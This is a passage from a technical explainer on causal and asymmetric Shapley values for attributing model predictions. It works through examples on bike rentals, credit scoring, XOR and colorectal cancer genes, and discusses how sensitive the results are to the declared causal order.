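Heskes and colleagues leave all orderings equally likely, so their causal shares satisfy all four axioms, including symmetry. Their v(S) is the average prediction when someone sets the features in S from outside and the other features respond. Their main example is a model that predicts bike rentals from the season and the weather. Moving a day from winter to summer would raise its temperature, but warming the city by ten degrees wouldn't change the season. Season can therefore receive credit for its effect on temperature, but temperature can't receive credit for revealing the season.

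### Direct and indirect effects

Setting a feature can change a prediction because the model uses that feature, because the feature influences others that the model uses, or both. To separate these two effects, suppose the features in S are already set and feature i is set next, and let X_R be the features still unknown after i.

- Direct effect: enter x_i in the model, but keep drawing X_R as before. This changes the average prediction by E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)] − v(S).
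- Indirect effect: now let X_R respond to the new value of i. This changes the average prediction by v(S ∪ {i}) − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The two effects add up to i's contribution in that ordering. Averaging each over all orderings splits i's share into a direct and an indirect part.

In the lender's model, the score is twice the salary, and we again assume that education raises salary with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant is one standard deviation above average in both. If education comes first, it raises the expected score by 1.6, all indirectly, and salary then adds 0.4 directly. If salary comes first, it adds 2 directly and education adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives causal shares of 0.8 for education, all indirect, and 1.2 for salary, all direct. The conditional shares are also 0.8 and 1.2, but the split into direct and indirect effects shows that the model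 doesn't use the education column.

Marginal shares have no indirect part, because in the marginal version the unknown features don't change with the known ones. The direct part of a causal share can still differ from the marginal share. Salary's direct part is 1.2 but its marginal share is 2, because education comes before salary in half of the orderings and has already raised the expected salary.

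The split is also useful in the simplified admissions example, where gender influences the choice of department. For a man applying to the first department, gender's causal share is 6 points in the fair data, all indirect, and 10.6 points in the unfair data, of which 5 are direct and 5.6 indirect. The direct part distinguishes the two cases without putting department first. But if the model used the applicant's title instead of gender, gender would have no direct effect even in the unfair data, and the indirect total would combine its influence through title with its influence through department.

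### Four graphs with the same data

Two features can be correlated for different reasons, and Heskes and colleagues compare four of them:

- Chain: the first feature causes the second, as season affects temperature.
- Fork: the second feature causes the first. In their example, a model predicts hotel occupancy from temperature and season, and uses only season.
- Common cause: a hidden factor influences both. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea, for example.
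- Mutual influence: each feature affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea are commonly thought to do.

By construction, the data look the same in all four cases, with E[X2 | X1 = x1] = αx1. The model is always f(x1, x2) = βx2, the formula of the lender's model. Marginal and ordinary conditional shares therefore can't depend on which graph is correct. The table uses α = 0.8, β = 2 and x1 = x2 = 1, and each cell gives the shares of x1 and x2.

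| Graph | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (x1 causes x2) | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 1.2 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| Fork (x2 causes x1) | 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Common cause | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Mutual influence | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2 |

Asymmetric causal values combine the causal value function with the causes-first rule. The table has only three patterns because the shares depend only on whether setting x1 changes the expected value of x2 and on which orderings count. Setting x1 changes the expected value of x2 in the chain and under mutual influence, but not in the other two graphs.

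Asymmetric conditional Shapley values are the same whether two features are correlated through a common cause or through mutual influence. Neither feature is only a cause or only an effect of the other in these cases, so the causes-first rule permits both orderings, and the conditional value function treats the correlation the same way whatever produced it. If obesity and apnoea share only a genetic cause, losing weight wouldn't relieve a patient's apnoea, but obesity still receives 0.8. Heskes and colleagues consider this unrealistic. It is a mistake only if the reader takes obesity's share to describe the effect of an intervention, rather than what knowing about a patient's obesity tells us about the prediction.

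In the chain, the causal and conditional shares agree only because the model doesn't use the cause. If the score were education plus twice the salary, the same applicant would score 3. The conditional shares would be 1.4 for education and 1.6 for salary, and the causal shares would be 1.8 and 1.2. Salary gets some credit for revealing education in the conditional version but not in the causal one.

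### A copy and the feature that causes it

We now return to the credit game in which B causes its exact copy C, the way group membership might determine neighbourhood. The applicant scores 60, and each cell gives the shares of A, B and C.

| The model uses | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 23.3, 18.3, 18.3 | 23.3, 36.7, 0 | 20, 40, 0 |
| A and C | 23.3, 18.3, 18.3 | 23.3, 36.7, 0 | 23.3, 18.3, 18.3 |

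If the model uses B, setting C changes neither B nor the score, so C is a null player and doesn't affect the other shares. If the model uses C, setting B also sets C, so v is the same as in the conditional version. B's 18.3 points are then all indirect, and C's are all direct.

If the model uses the ancestor, and only then, causal values give the copy no credit and leave the other shares unchanged, as Kumar and colleagues expected of asymmetric values. Adding any number of columns that the model doesn't use, and that influence nothing it does use, also leaves the existing shares unchanged, and the added columns get no credit. The applicant's account number, which received 33.3 points in the conditional version, gets zero.

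The two auditors could still disagree about a redlining model that uses neighbourhood, because group membership receives 40 points when neighbourhood isn't a player and 18.3 when it is.

Causal values can also use impossible inputs. To compute v(C), we set C to 1 and leave B unchanged, so half of the cases have B = 0 and C = 1, a combination no real applicant has. Suppose a model uses A and B but adds 240 points whenever A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The extra points never affect a real score, yet the causal shares change from 20, 40 and 0 to 30, −10 and 40. Conditional shares don't change. Causes-first shares don't change either, because they never add C before B. Causal values are therefore only a partial improvement for someone who objects to marginal values because they test the model on impossible rows.

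### What the analyst has to declare

Few analysts could draw a complete causal graph of their features, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal order. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group with more than one feature, the analyst also specifies whether the features are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. The result is a *causal chain graph*, which has arrows between groups and undirected links within them.

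To compute v(S), the software fills in the missing features one group at a time, in causal order. It draws each missing feature from its distribution given all the features in earlier groups, whether these are known or already drawn. The draw also depends on the known features in the same group if that group's features influence each other, but not if their dependence comes from a common cause. It never uses known features from later groups, so a known temperature has no effect on the season drawn.

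Marginal and conditional values are special cases of this procedure. If all features form a single group, assuming a common cause gives marginal values and assuming mutual influence gives conditional ones. Causal values require slightly more knowledge than the asymmetric conditional method, which needs only the order of the groups.

The procedure treats all dependence between an earlier and a later group as an effect of the earlier one. Suppose parental wealth raises both education and salary, and an extra standard deviation of education raises salary by only 0.5, although their correlation is 0.8. The correct causal shares would be 0.5 for education and 1.5 for salary. An analyst who placed education before salary in a chain graph would report 0.8 and 1.2.

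Work on *do-Shapley values*, which explain the real outcome instead of the model's prediction, deals with such hidden causes more explicitly. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph and allows hidden common causes as long as v(S) is *identifiable* for every coalition, meaning that the graph and ordinary observational data are enough to determine it. Witter and colleagues prove that every coalition is identifiable if and only if each intervention on a single feature is, so an analyst with 20 features needs 20 checks instead of more than a million.

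The 2025 paper also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, which rules out exact copies. If B and C never differ, no amount of data can show which of them affects the outcome. It is easier to find out which one affects a model's output, because we can run the model on a row where they differ.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The data cover 731 days and have seven features: the number of days since January 2011, the sine and cosine of the time of year, temperature, "feeling temperature", wind speed and humidity. They trained an XGBoost model for 100 rounds on a random 80 per cent of the days. Olsen trained the same kind of model in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a tutorial for the shapr package, and its root-mean-square error on the remaining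 days was about 800 rentals.

The declared order was the day count first, then the two season variables, then the four weather variables. The season variables were assumed to share a common cause, and the weather variables to influence one another. In Olsen's code, the analyst supplies all of this as one ordered list and three true-or-false entries.

The authors had "no clue" how the weather variables affect one another, so they assumed mutual influence. This is still a strong assumption. It implies, for example, that changing how warm a day feels would change its actual temperature.

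Across the test days, marginal values attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values gave season much more credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter.

The next comparison is between two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October, at 13 degrees, and 6,241 for 3 December, at 13.27 degrees. This temperature is low for October and high for December.

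The paper shows the shares for these days only as bars in a chart, so we use the lender's formula to illustrate the differences. Let x1 be how warm the season usually is and x2 the day's temperature, with α = 0.8 and β = 2 as before. Both days have x2 = 0, the yearly average. We set x1 to 0.5 for October and −1 for December. Each cell gives the shares of season and temperature.

| Day | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
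|---|---|---|---|
| October | 0, 0 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| December | 0, 0 | −0.8, 0.8 | −1.6, 1.6 |

The marginal version explains both days identically. In the causal and asymmetric versions, the December season lowers the prediction and the unusually warm weather raises it. The asymmetric shares are twice as large as the causal ones because the asymmetric version always puts season first in the ordering.

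The trained model showed a similar contrast. Its marginal shares were nearly the same on both days and gave almost all the credit to temperature. Asymmetric shares gave most of the credit to season. Causal shares credited both season and temperature and differed between the days, and the authors consider them the most natural explanation.

Jullum and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapr and also found that asymmetric values give more credit to season, while marginal and ordinary conditional values give more to temperature. They left out the causal version with all orderings, so their comparison doesn't test the method that Heskes and colleagues recommend for these two days. Asymmetric values need less computation because the declared order leaves only 20 of the 128 coalitions to evaluate.

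In both experiments, asymmetric conditional and asymmetric causal values were almost the same. They are identical unless some group of features has a common cause. Here only the sine and cosine of the time of year form such a group, and they are almost uncorrelated over whole years. This comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the extra information that causal values require is worth supplying.

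The bike data also contain redundant features. The day count comes first in the declared order and determines the time of year exactly. The season variables can add nothing after that, so the causes-first rule should give them zero. The published asymmetric shares instead give season the most emphasis.

This is probably because the authors assumed a multivariate normal distribution, which can represent only straight-line relationships. Over two full years, the day count has almost no correlation with the cosine of the time of year, so the software treats the two as nearly unrelated. With exact distributions, much of the credit given to season would move to the day count in the causal version too. An analyst who uses the day count only to represent the growing popularity of bike rental could avoid this by not declaring the day count a cause of season.

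### Whether people explain things this way

Heskes and colleagues support their method partly with psychology. According to *norm theory*, published by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller in 1986, people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. For a 13-degree December day, the obvious comparison is an ordinary December day, but marginal values compare its temperature with temperatures from the whole year. This is a good argument against marginal values here, but asymmetric values also compare the temperature with what is normal for the season.

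Psychology doesn't settle which orderings to use either. The paper cites a tradition in which people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orderings. It also cites evidence that people give most of the credit to the first cause in a sequence of events, which resembles the causes-first rule. It concludes that the better choice may depend on the context, and adds that asymmetric values are more sensitive to mistakes in the causal assumptions.

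Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average over all contrasts is a sensible summary, because people find only some contrasts meaningful. Someone asking about the December day would probably want to know what the temperature adds given that it is December. But in half of the orderings, temperature enters before any given season variable.

*Causal Shapley Values* acknowledged in 2020 that user studies were still needed to find out whether causal values meet people's needs, and no such study has come to light since. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by co-author Bucur, lists later studies of the spread of Covid-19 and of deaths among dialysis patients, but no tests with users.

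*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) studies other Shapley values and is only indirectly relevant. It describes an experiment in which 34 people saw a small decision tree for disease risk and divided the credit between fever and cough. Equal shares were the most common answer. The tree showed how the model combined the two symptoms, so the result isn't evidence of how people divide credit between a cause and its effect.

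In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. They compared eight versions of Shapley values against showing no explanation. No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The researchers excluded causal values because these need generative models or assumptions that are often impractical in systems that must respond quickly. Heskes and colleagues hope that more intuitive explanations will increase trust, but warn that people place too much trust in explanation tools. A test of causal values would therefore need to measure whether people make better decisions, as well as whether they find the explanations natural.

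### Crediting arrows instead of features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) take another approach in *Shapley Flow*, giving credit to the arrows in the causal graph. They prove that their method is the only one that satisfies a version of the Shapley axioms for graphs. In the lender's example, a reader could see how much credit flows from education to salary and how much from salary to the score.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also credits arrows, but gives each feature a single share, which is the total credit for its outgoing arrows. Setting an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes to another and leaves all other arrows unchanged. The arrows enter in random order, except that those leading into a feature must come before those leading out of it.

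In the lender's model, this gives education 1.6 points and salary 0.4, the same as the causes-first rule. In the game with A, B and C, the shares are 20, 40 and 0 if the model uses B, and 23.3, 36.7 and 0 if it uses C. These shares depend on which copy the model uses, unlike asymmetric values, but B gets most of the credit in both cases, which it does not under causal values.

Sun and colleagues have two main objections to the 2020 methods. The first is that the causes-first rule gives an ancestor no share of what it and its descendants add only in combination. When arrows are the players, education's direct arrow to the score can enter after salary's, so education can get a share. The second is that ordinary causal values set an effect to its observed value without its cause, which they say makes little sense because the effect may have that value only because of the cause.

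In the researchers' experiments, the new method came closest to a benchmark of desirable shares. On census income data with a neural network, its mean absolute error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal values and 0.63 for asymmetric values. The researchers built the benchmark by splitting each ancestor into separate copies, one for each outgoing arrow, and adding up the copies' shares. Because their method divides credit in almost the same way, its low error is weak evidence that its explanations are better.

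## How the shares change with the causal knowledge supplied

Sun and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the same causal graph they used to build the benchmark, so their error figures don't measure the effect of incomplete or wrong causal knowledge. Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that in Frye and colleagues' own experiments, the shares depend on how much the analyst knows about which features influence which. They called this "a significant limitation".

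In the census experiment, sex went from a relatively small value to the largest one. But the experiment compares only two states of knowledge, no causal knowledge and a rule that four features fixed at birth come first. The credit game allows a finer test.

### One prediction under eight declared orders

The applicant still scores 60, and C is still an exact copy of B. We keep the model, the data and the conditional value function fixed and change only the causal order the analyst declares. We give equal weight to every ordering of the features that the declared order permits. Each row of the table below follows from what the features add in the six possible orderings. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 otherwise. The first copy to enter adds 50 points if A is already in and 30 if it isn't, and the second copy adds nothing.

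| Declared order | Permitted orderings | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All six | 23.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| B before C | ABC, BAC, BCA | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 |
| C before B | ACB, CAB, CBA | 23.3 | 0 | 36.7 |
| A before B | ABC, ACB, CAB | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| A before B and C | ABC, ACB | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B before C | ABC, BAC | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B before A and C | BAC, BCA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
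| A, then B, then C | ABC | 10 | 50 | 0 |

B's share ranges from 0 to 50 of the 60 points, and A's from 10 to 30. Kumar et al. were right that the effect can be large.

Part of the change comes from the order of B and C, which carry the same information, and the rest comes from the position of A, which is independent of both. Declaring that A comes before B therefore adds a causal link of zero strength, but it still changes the shares. If the analyst has already declared B before C, also putting A first moves 13.3 points from A to B.

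If the analyst declares only that A comes before B and leaves C unplaced, B loses credit to C, even though C is a copy of B. C can still enter before A, so it receives credit that B can't and ends up with 26.7 points against B's 16.7.

Putting both A and B before C gives 20, 40 and 0, so A and B have the same shares as they had without the copy. Kumar and colleagues expected this result from the causes-first rule in general. It holds here because C is last in every permitted ordering and so can't affect how often A comes before B. An analyst who sorts features into an early and a late group, as in the census experiment, would get this result by putting A and B in the early group and C alone in the late one. But A doesn't influence C, so the analyst would be declaring another link with no strength.

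The objection covers three situations. An analyst may know only part of the causal order, get the order wrong, or correctly declare a link that is too weak to matter much.

### Knowing only part of the order

Frye and colleagues designed their method for partial causal knowledge. They describe a continuum from ordinary Shapley values, where the analyst specifies no causal knowledge, to a single permitted ordering of the features, where the analyst knows the full causal order. They think a method that required a complete causal graph would rarely be usable, because data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features.

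This is a good reply for incomplete knowledge, because a method isn't flawed just because its answer changes as the analyst learns more. With equal weights, the shares under a partial order are the average of the shares under each ordering it permits. Adding correct knowledge removes some of those orderings, so it can narrow the range of possible answers but never widen it. With nothing declared, B's share in a single ordering ranges over 0–50 points. Declaring B before C narrows this to 30–50 points.

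The reported share doesn't show how much causal knowledge was supplied. B's 18.3 points with none supplied look as definite as its 50 points under a complete causal order.

The method also treats not knowing about a link the same as knowing that there isn't one. Suppose one analyst has established that B causes C and that A is unrelated to both. Another knows that B causes C but doesn't know how A relates to either. Both declare B before C and report shares of 23.3, 36.7 and 0. The first analyst already knows the whole graph, but the second might later learn something that changes B's share to 30 or 50.

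### Declaring the wrong order

If the analyst mistakenly reverses the order of B and C, 36.7 points move from one column to the other. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the output, because the shares still add up to 60, or from the data, because the two columns are identical.

Frye and colleagues accept that incorrect causal relationships would "negate the benefits" of their method. They tell users to include causal information only after an expert has verified it, and they regard this responsibility as a necessary part of the method's flexibility, not a flaw. That is reasonable when the causal order is not in doubt, as with a person's age and occupation. It is less reassuring for an audit, because the lender may supply the expert, and declaring that neighbourhood precedes group membership in the causal order would reduce group membership's share to zero.

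Heskes and colleagues say that causal values with all orderings equally likely are much less sensitive to such mistakes. In the credit game, they are less sensitive but still change. If the model uses B, the causal shares are 20, 40 and 0 when the analyst declares that B causes C, and 23.3, 18.3 and 18.3 when the analyst declares the reverse. B's share changes by 21.7 points, compared with 36.7 under the causes-first rule. Declaring a link between A and B does not change the causal shares, because setting either one leaves the other unchanged.

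### A link with no strength: the XOR experiment

Heskes and colleagues studied this difference with the XOR function, which returns 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they are equal. A parameter ε sets how strongly the features depend on each other. The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability (1 + ε)/4, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability (1 − ε)/4. The features are independent when ε = 0 and almost always equal when ε is close to 1.

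The case to explain is (0,0), where the output is 0. The average output is (1 − ε)/2, so the shares must add up to −(1 − ε)/2.

At ε = 0, the average output is 1/2. Learning that the first feature is 0 leaves the expected output at 1/2, because the second feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds nothing, and the other adds −1/2. With both orderings allowed, each feature gets −1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, only the ordering that puts it first remains. The asymmetric shares then change to 0 and −1/2, even though the model and data are the same and the declared link has no strength.

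When ε = 0, declaring the causal link leaves the causal shares at −1/4 each. These shares are still averaged over both orderings, so the link can affect them only by changing v(S), and v(S) doesn't change because setting the first feature has no effect on the second. As ε grows from zero, the first feature's causal share stays at −1/4 and the second's rises gradually.

The researchers checked these formulas by training 100 neural networks for each strength, each on 100 cases drawn at that strength, and computing each network's shares for (0,0). The jump in the asymmetric shares was clearest in the difference between the two features' shares. The causal shares were equal at ε = 0 and separated slowly as the strength increased.

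The jump depends on the interaction between the features. If two features are independent, declaring an order moves half of their interaction from the first feature to the second. The interaction is −1/2 in the XOR case, so −1/4 moves. In the credit game with only A and B, the interaction is 20 points, so declaring A first lowers A's share from 20 to 10. If the features don't interact either, the order doesn't change their shares. For example, in the lender's model that uses only salary, the order of education and salary would make no difference if the two were unrelated.

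Even a correct causal link can change the shares by far more than its strength seems to justify. If A raised the probability of B by a tenth of a percentage point, A would be a real ancestor of B, and declaring this would move nearly as many points as declaring a link with no strength. This is the most serious form of the objection because the analyst's knowledge is correct. A link with no strength could be dismissed as wrong information, since a feature that has no influence on another isn't its cause.

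Causal values compare less favourably when the link is strong. The table shows results from the published formulas for several link strengths, and each cell gives the shares of the first and second features. When the analyst declares no direction, the marginal and conditional versions give the same shares in this example.

| Strength ε | No direction declared | First causes second, asymmetric | First causes second, causal |
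|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, −0.4 | −0.25, −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.125, −0.125 | 0, −0.25 | −0.25, 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.05, −0.05 | 0, −0.1 | −0.25, 0.15 |

Declaring the direction changes each asymmetric share by (1 − ε)/4 and each causal share by ε/4, so the causal shares change more when the strength ε is above 0.5. At 0.8, the second feature's causal share is positive even though the output is at its minimum, because setting that feature from outside breaks its usual agreement with the first and raises the expected output from 0.1 to 0.5. Heskes and colleagues claim a clear advantage in this example only for small causal strengths, and the formulas support that claim. It seems better for an explanation to be sensitive to strong links than to weak ones, since an analyst is more likely to know the direction of a strong link.

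### When the order in time is clear

Heskes and colleagues concede that asymmetric values may be preferable when causes have a clear order in time. Their supplement includes an example with such an order, in which they trained a small neural network to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. One of its seven features was the number of copies a person carries of APOE4, a gene variant known to be a risk factor for the build-up of the protein amyloid beta. They specified a causal order with APOE4, age, gender and education first, amyloid beta second, and two other biological measurements last.

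The features depended on one another only weakly, so the causal shares were similar to the marginal ones. The asymmetric shares separated people with different numbers of APOE4 copies more clearly, because APOE4 received all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta.

People have their genes before any protein builds up, so this part of the causal order is unlikely to be wrong. But the order in time doesn't show whether one feature influences the other, or how strongly, so a weak link can still move a large share of the credit if the two features interact.

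### Whether equal weights are neutral

An analyst who is unsure of the causal order could declare nothing and use ordinary Shapley values. Giving all orderings equal weight is still an assumption, although Frye and colleagues describe this choice as the one that assumes least about the data. B comes before C in half of the orderings, so the shares are the same as the average of the results for "B before C" and "C before B". If B is membership of a group that people are born into and C is their neighbourhood, C cannot cause B, but the default still gives that direction half the weight.

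Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B comes before C could weight the two results accordingly and report shares of 23.3, 33 and 3.7. The general definition of asymmetric values allows this weighting, but the causes-first rule doesn't, because it either enforces an order or ignores it.

Equal weights are also not neutral, because the shares they give depend on which features are listed. Adding the copy changed A's share, although nobody had learned anything new about A.

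The best argument for equal weights is that they leave less room for manipulation, because a lender can't choose an order of features that suits it. It can still choose which columns to record. Equal weights are therefore a useful convention for comparing explanations from different organisations, though they don't accurately represent ignorance of the causal structure.

Causal Shapley values always require a causal assumption, because even an analyst who puts every feature into one group must decide whether the features are dependent because of a common cause or because they influence each other.

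### Tests with wrong and learned graphs

Experiments that deliberately give a Shapley explanation a wrong causal graph are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest is in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method averages over the orderings that a causal graph permits, and also lets the analyst weight each feature so that it tends to enter earlier or later.

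The researchers returned to the census data with 12 features and a neural network the same size as the original. They compared the original rule, which placed four features before the other eight, with a more detailed graph that added relations suggested by an AI system, such as education before occupation. The values changed noticeably, and the researchers concluded that a coarse graph may significantly alter the results. The experiment shows that more detail matters, but it doesn't show which graph is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true graph for these data.

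Lee and colleagues then altered the detailed graph. They removed each of its 12 basic arrows in turn and, in separate runs, added 20 others one at a time. They measured each effect as the length of the vector of changes in the values, divided by the length of the original vector. For most single changes, this ratio was below 0.05 and the correlation between the old and new values was above 0.97. Changing a few of the arrows had visibly larger effects, as did cutting the graph into two equal halves.

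Removing the arrow from B to C in the credit game gives 0.6 on the same measure, more than ten times the census result. The two results are compatible because the order of two census features that share little information probably matters little, whereas B and C share all their information. The census result is therefore reassuring about a typical arrow, but not about an arrow between two redundant features, the case that started the dispute over players.

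None of these changes reversed an arrow, so the experiment tests missing and superfluous causal knowledge but not wrong causal directions. The values are also averages over the data set. Increases for some people can cancel decreases for others, so the explanation of a single prediction could change more than the average does.

The same researchers also varied the weight of one feature at a time, from 1/256 to 256 times that of the others, without changing the graph. Age, sex and race lost value when they tended to enter later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained value. Native country and relationship were the least stable features, and marital status was among the stable ones.

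An analyst without expert knowledge might try to learn the graph from the data, a process called *causal discovery*. Frye and colleagues were cautious about this in 2020 because the available methods varied widely in performance. *Causal SHAP* (2025) nevertheless uses a discovered graph to weight the features. It estimates each feature's total causal effect on the target and divides the size of that effect by the sum of the sizes for all features. It then multiplies the feature's usual Shapley weights by this ratio and rescales the shares so that they add up to the prediction.

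A feature with no path to the target in the graph gets a share of zero, so one missing arrow can remove a feature from the explanation, however much the model relies on it. Redundant features are especially at risk because, if columns B and C are identical, the data don't show which one an arrow should start from. If a discovery method connects C to the target and leaves B unconnected, B's share is zero.

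Related methods that explain the real outcome instead of the model's prediction have a similar weakness. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* acknowledges that its techniques are sensitive to errors in the graph and don't yet have *doubly robust* guarantees, which would keep an estimate correct when one of the two models behind it is wrong.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a different method, which divides a prediction by following the model's gradients along causal paths, without averaging over orderings. The researchers removed, added or reversed 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the arrows in a synthetic causal model and in a gene-regulation network. Accuracy fell when they removed or reversed arrows, but adding superfluous arrows did little harm. They had re-estimated the strengths of the links for each graph with added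 arrows, so a superfluous link could get a strength near zero. The causes-first rule has no such correction, because it uses only the direction of a link.

*CAFÉ* (2025) describes a test of whether a model still depends on information it was meant to forget. With the correct graphs of two standard test networks, the test scored 0.936 and 0.951 for ranking features by influence. With random errors in 5 to 20 per cent of the graph, it still scored at least 0.89, but the average error in the size of the effects roughly doubled at 20 per cent. If Shapley explanations behave similarly, a reader could rely on the ranking of the features more than on the number of points each receives. They may not, since reversing a single arrow in the credit game moves B from first place to last.

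### Reporting a range

Analysts can deal with much of this uncertainty by recomputing the shares under every causal order the experts consider possible and reporting the lowest and highest share for each feature. Lee and colleagues recommend a simpler version: change one arrow at a time and rank the arrows by how much each change affects the result. The experts can then spend their time on the arrows that affect it most.

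The full check needs little extra computation for conditional values because their value function doesn't depend on the declared order. An analyst who has calculated v(S) for every coalition can reuse the results for each order. But causal values require a new value function for each graph. If the experts disagree about five pairs of features, each of which could have an arrow in either direction or none, there are at most 243 graphs to consider.

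Suppose the experts on the credit model agree that group membership B comes before neighbourhood C but can't agree on where A belongs. A then gets 10 to 30 points, B gets 30 to 50, and C always gets zero. An auditor can report, without resolving the disagreement, that group membership accounts for at least half of the applicant's score.

If the experts also can't rule out that C comes before B, the shares of B and C each range from 0 to 50 points and can't show which of them deserves the credit. A's share is still between 10 and 30 points, so B and C together receive between 30 and 50. The auditor could report that range for the pair as a single player and leave the division between the two columns open.

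## Genes and tumour stage in colorectal cancer

Medical researchers often predict how a cancer patient will fare from thousands of gene measurements and a few clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage. The genes usually add little once the model has the clinical facts. *Asymmetric Shapley values to quantify the importance of genes in clinico-genomic applications* (Goedhart, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from colorectal cancer, where a model with only clinical facts had a *C-index* of 0.72 and a model that also used gene data had one of 0.73. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who relapses first, so guessing would score 0.5.

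Genes may matter in this disease even if removing them barely reduces the model's performance. If genes influence how far a tumour spreads, its stage already contains much of their information, and the model can use the stage instead. Similarly, removing one salary column doesn't reduce performance while the other remains.

Mark van de Wiel, Jeroen Goedhart, Martin Jullum and Kjersti Aas combine two methods in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (March 2026). They merge hundreds of gene measurements into one player and require the gene information to enter before tumour stage.

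### The patients and the assumed graph

The patient data come from *mcsurvdata*, a package for the R programming language by Caballe Mestres, Berenguer Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini. It merges four groups of colorectal cancer patients, with their clinical records and gene expression profiles, which measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Van de Wiel and his co-authors used the 845 patients with a recorded outcome, of whom 253 had an event such as a relapse. There were 56 patients in stage I, 423 in stage II, 308 in stage III and 58 in stage IV. The researchers trained their models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169.

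The clinical features are stage, age, sex and whether the tumour was on the left or right side. The gene features include the expression of the 500 genes that varied most between patients (using all 21,292 genes gave very similar results) and the tumour's molecular subtype, one of four established types based on expression. The researchers added a third gene feature by training a random forest to predict stage from expression.

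In the assumed causal graph, genes influence stage, and both help predict the outcome. Age, sex and tumour site are correlated with genes and stage, but the researchers do not specify a direction for these links.

The genes are represented by three players: the 500 expression values together, subtype, and predicted stage. The researchers report the sum of their shares as the genes' share. Subtype and predicted stage are both calculated from expression, so they are largely redundant. In ordinary Shapley values, tumour stage enters before all the gene information in a quarter of the orderings when there are three gene players, but in half when there is one. Splitting the gene information into three players can therefore raise the genes' total share and lower the share of tumour stage.

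### Weights for coalitions

The researchers explain their calculation with one gene player G, stage D and one other feature C. Requiring G to come before D leaves three orderings, GDC, GCD and CGD, each with a weight of 1/3. We can then count how often each player joins each coalition:

| Player | Coalition it joins | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| G | Empty | 2/3 |
| G | C | 1/3 |
| D | G | 1/3 |
| D | G and C | 2/3 |
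| C | Empty | 1/3 |
| C | G | 1/3 |
| C | G and D | 1/3 |

Stage (D) can join a coalition only if G is already present, so it never joins the empty coalition or the coalition containing only C. In an ordinary Shapley value, these two coalitions together receive half of the weight for D.

The general rule for player i joining coalition S is:

weight = (permitted orderings of S) × (permitted orderings of the players left after i) / (all permitted orderings)

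For D joining G and C, the weight is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Unlike ordinary Shapley weights, these weights depend on which player joins as well as on the size of the coalition.

### A simulation in which the ranking reverses

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with one gene, a continuous measure of disease stage and two other variables. The outcome depends linearly on the gene and on the square of stage. The gene strongly influences stage, with a correlation of 0.82. Of the other two variables, one affects only the outcome, and the other is correlated with stage but has no effect of its own. The table shows how much of the variation in the outcome each method attributes to each variable.

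| Method | Gene | Stage | Variable with its own effect | Variable correlated with stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary conditional | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Conditional, gene before stage | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The gene is half as important as stage without a declared order and almost twice as important with one. An exact calculation from the published equations gives 0.46 for the gene and 0.31 for stage, so the ranking still reverses, though less sharply than in the test sample.

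Here, the ordinary conditional values are the average of the values under the two opposite orders, because half of all orderings put the gene before stage. We can therefore calculate that if the researchers had put stage first, the gene would have received about 0.02 and stage about 0.74. The order strongly affects the ranking in this simulation, but the researchers' only reason for knowing that the gene comes first is that they generated the data.

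### Why they don't refit the model or use marginal values

One could also compute v(S) by training a new model on only the features in S. If every model were the best possible one, this would give the same answer as averaging the original model's predictions. The researchers reject this method mainly because the smaller models can have the wrong form, and partly because training many models is slow.

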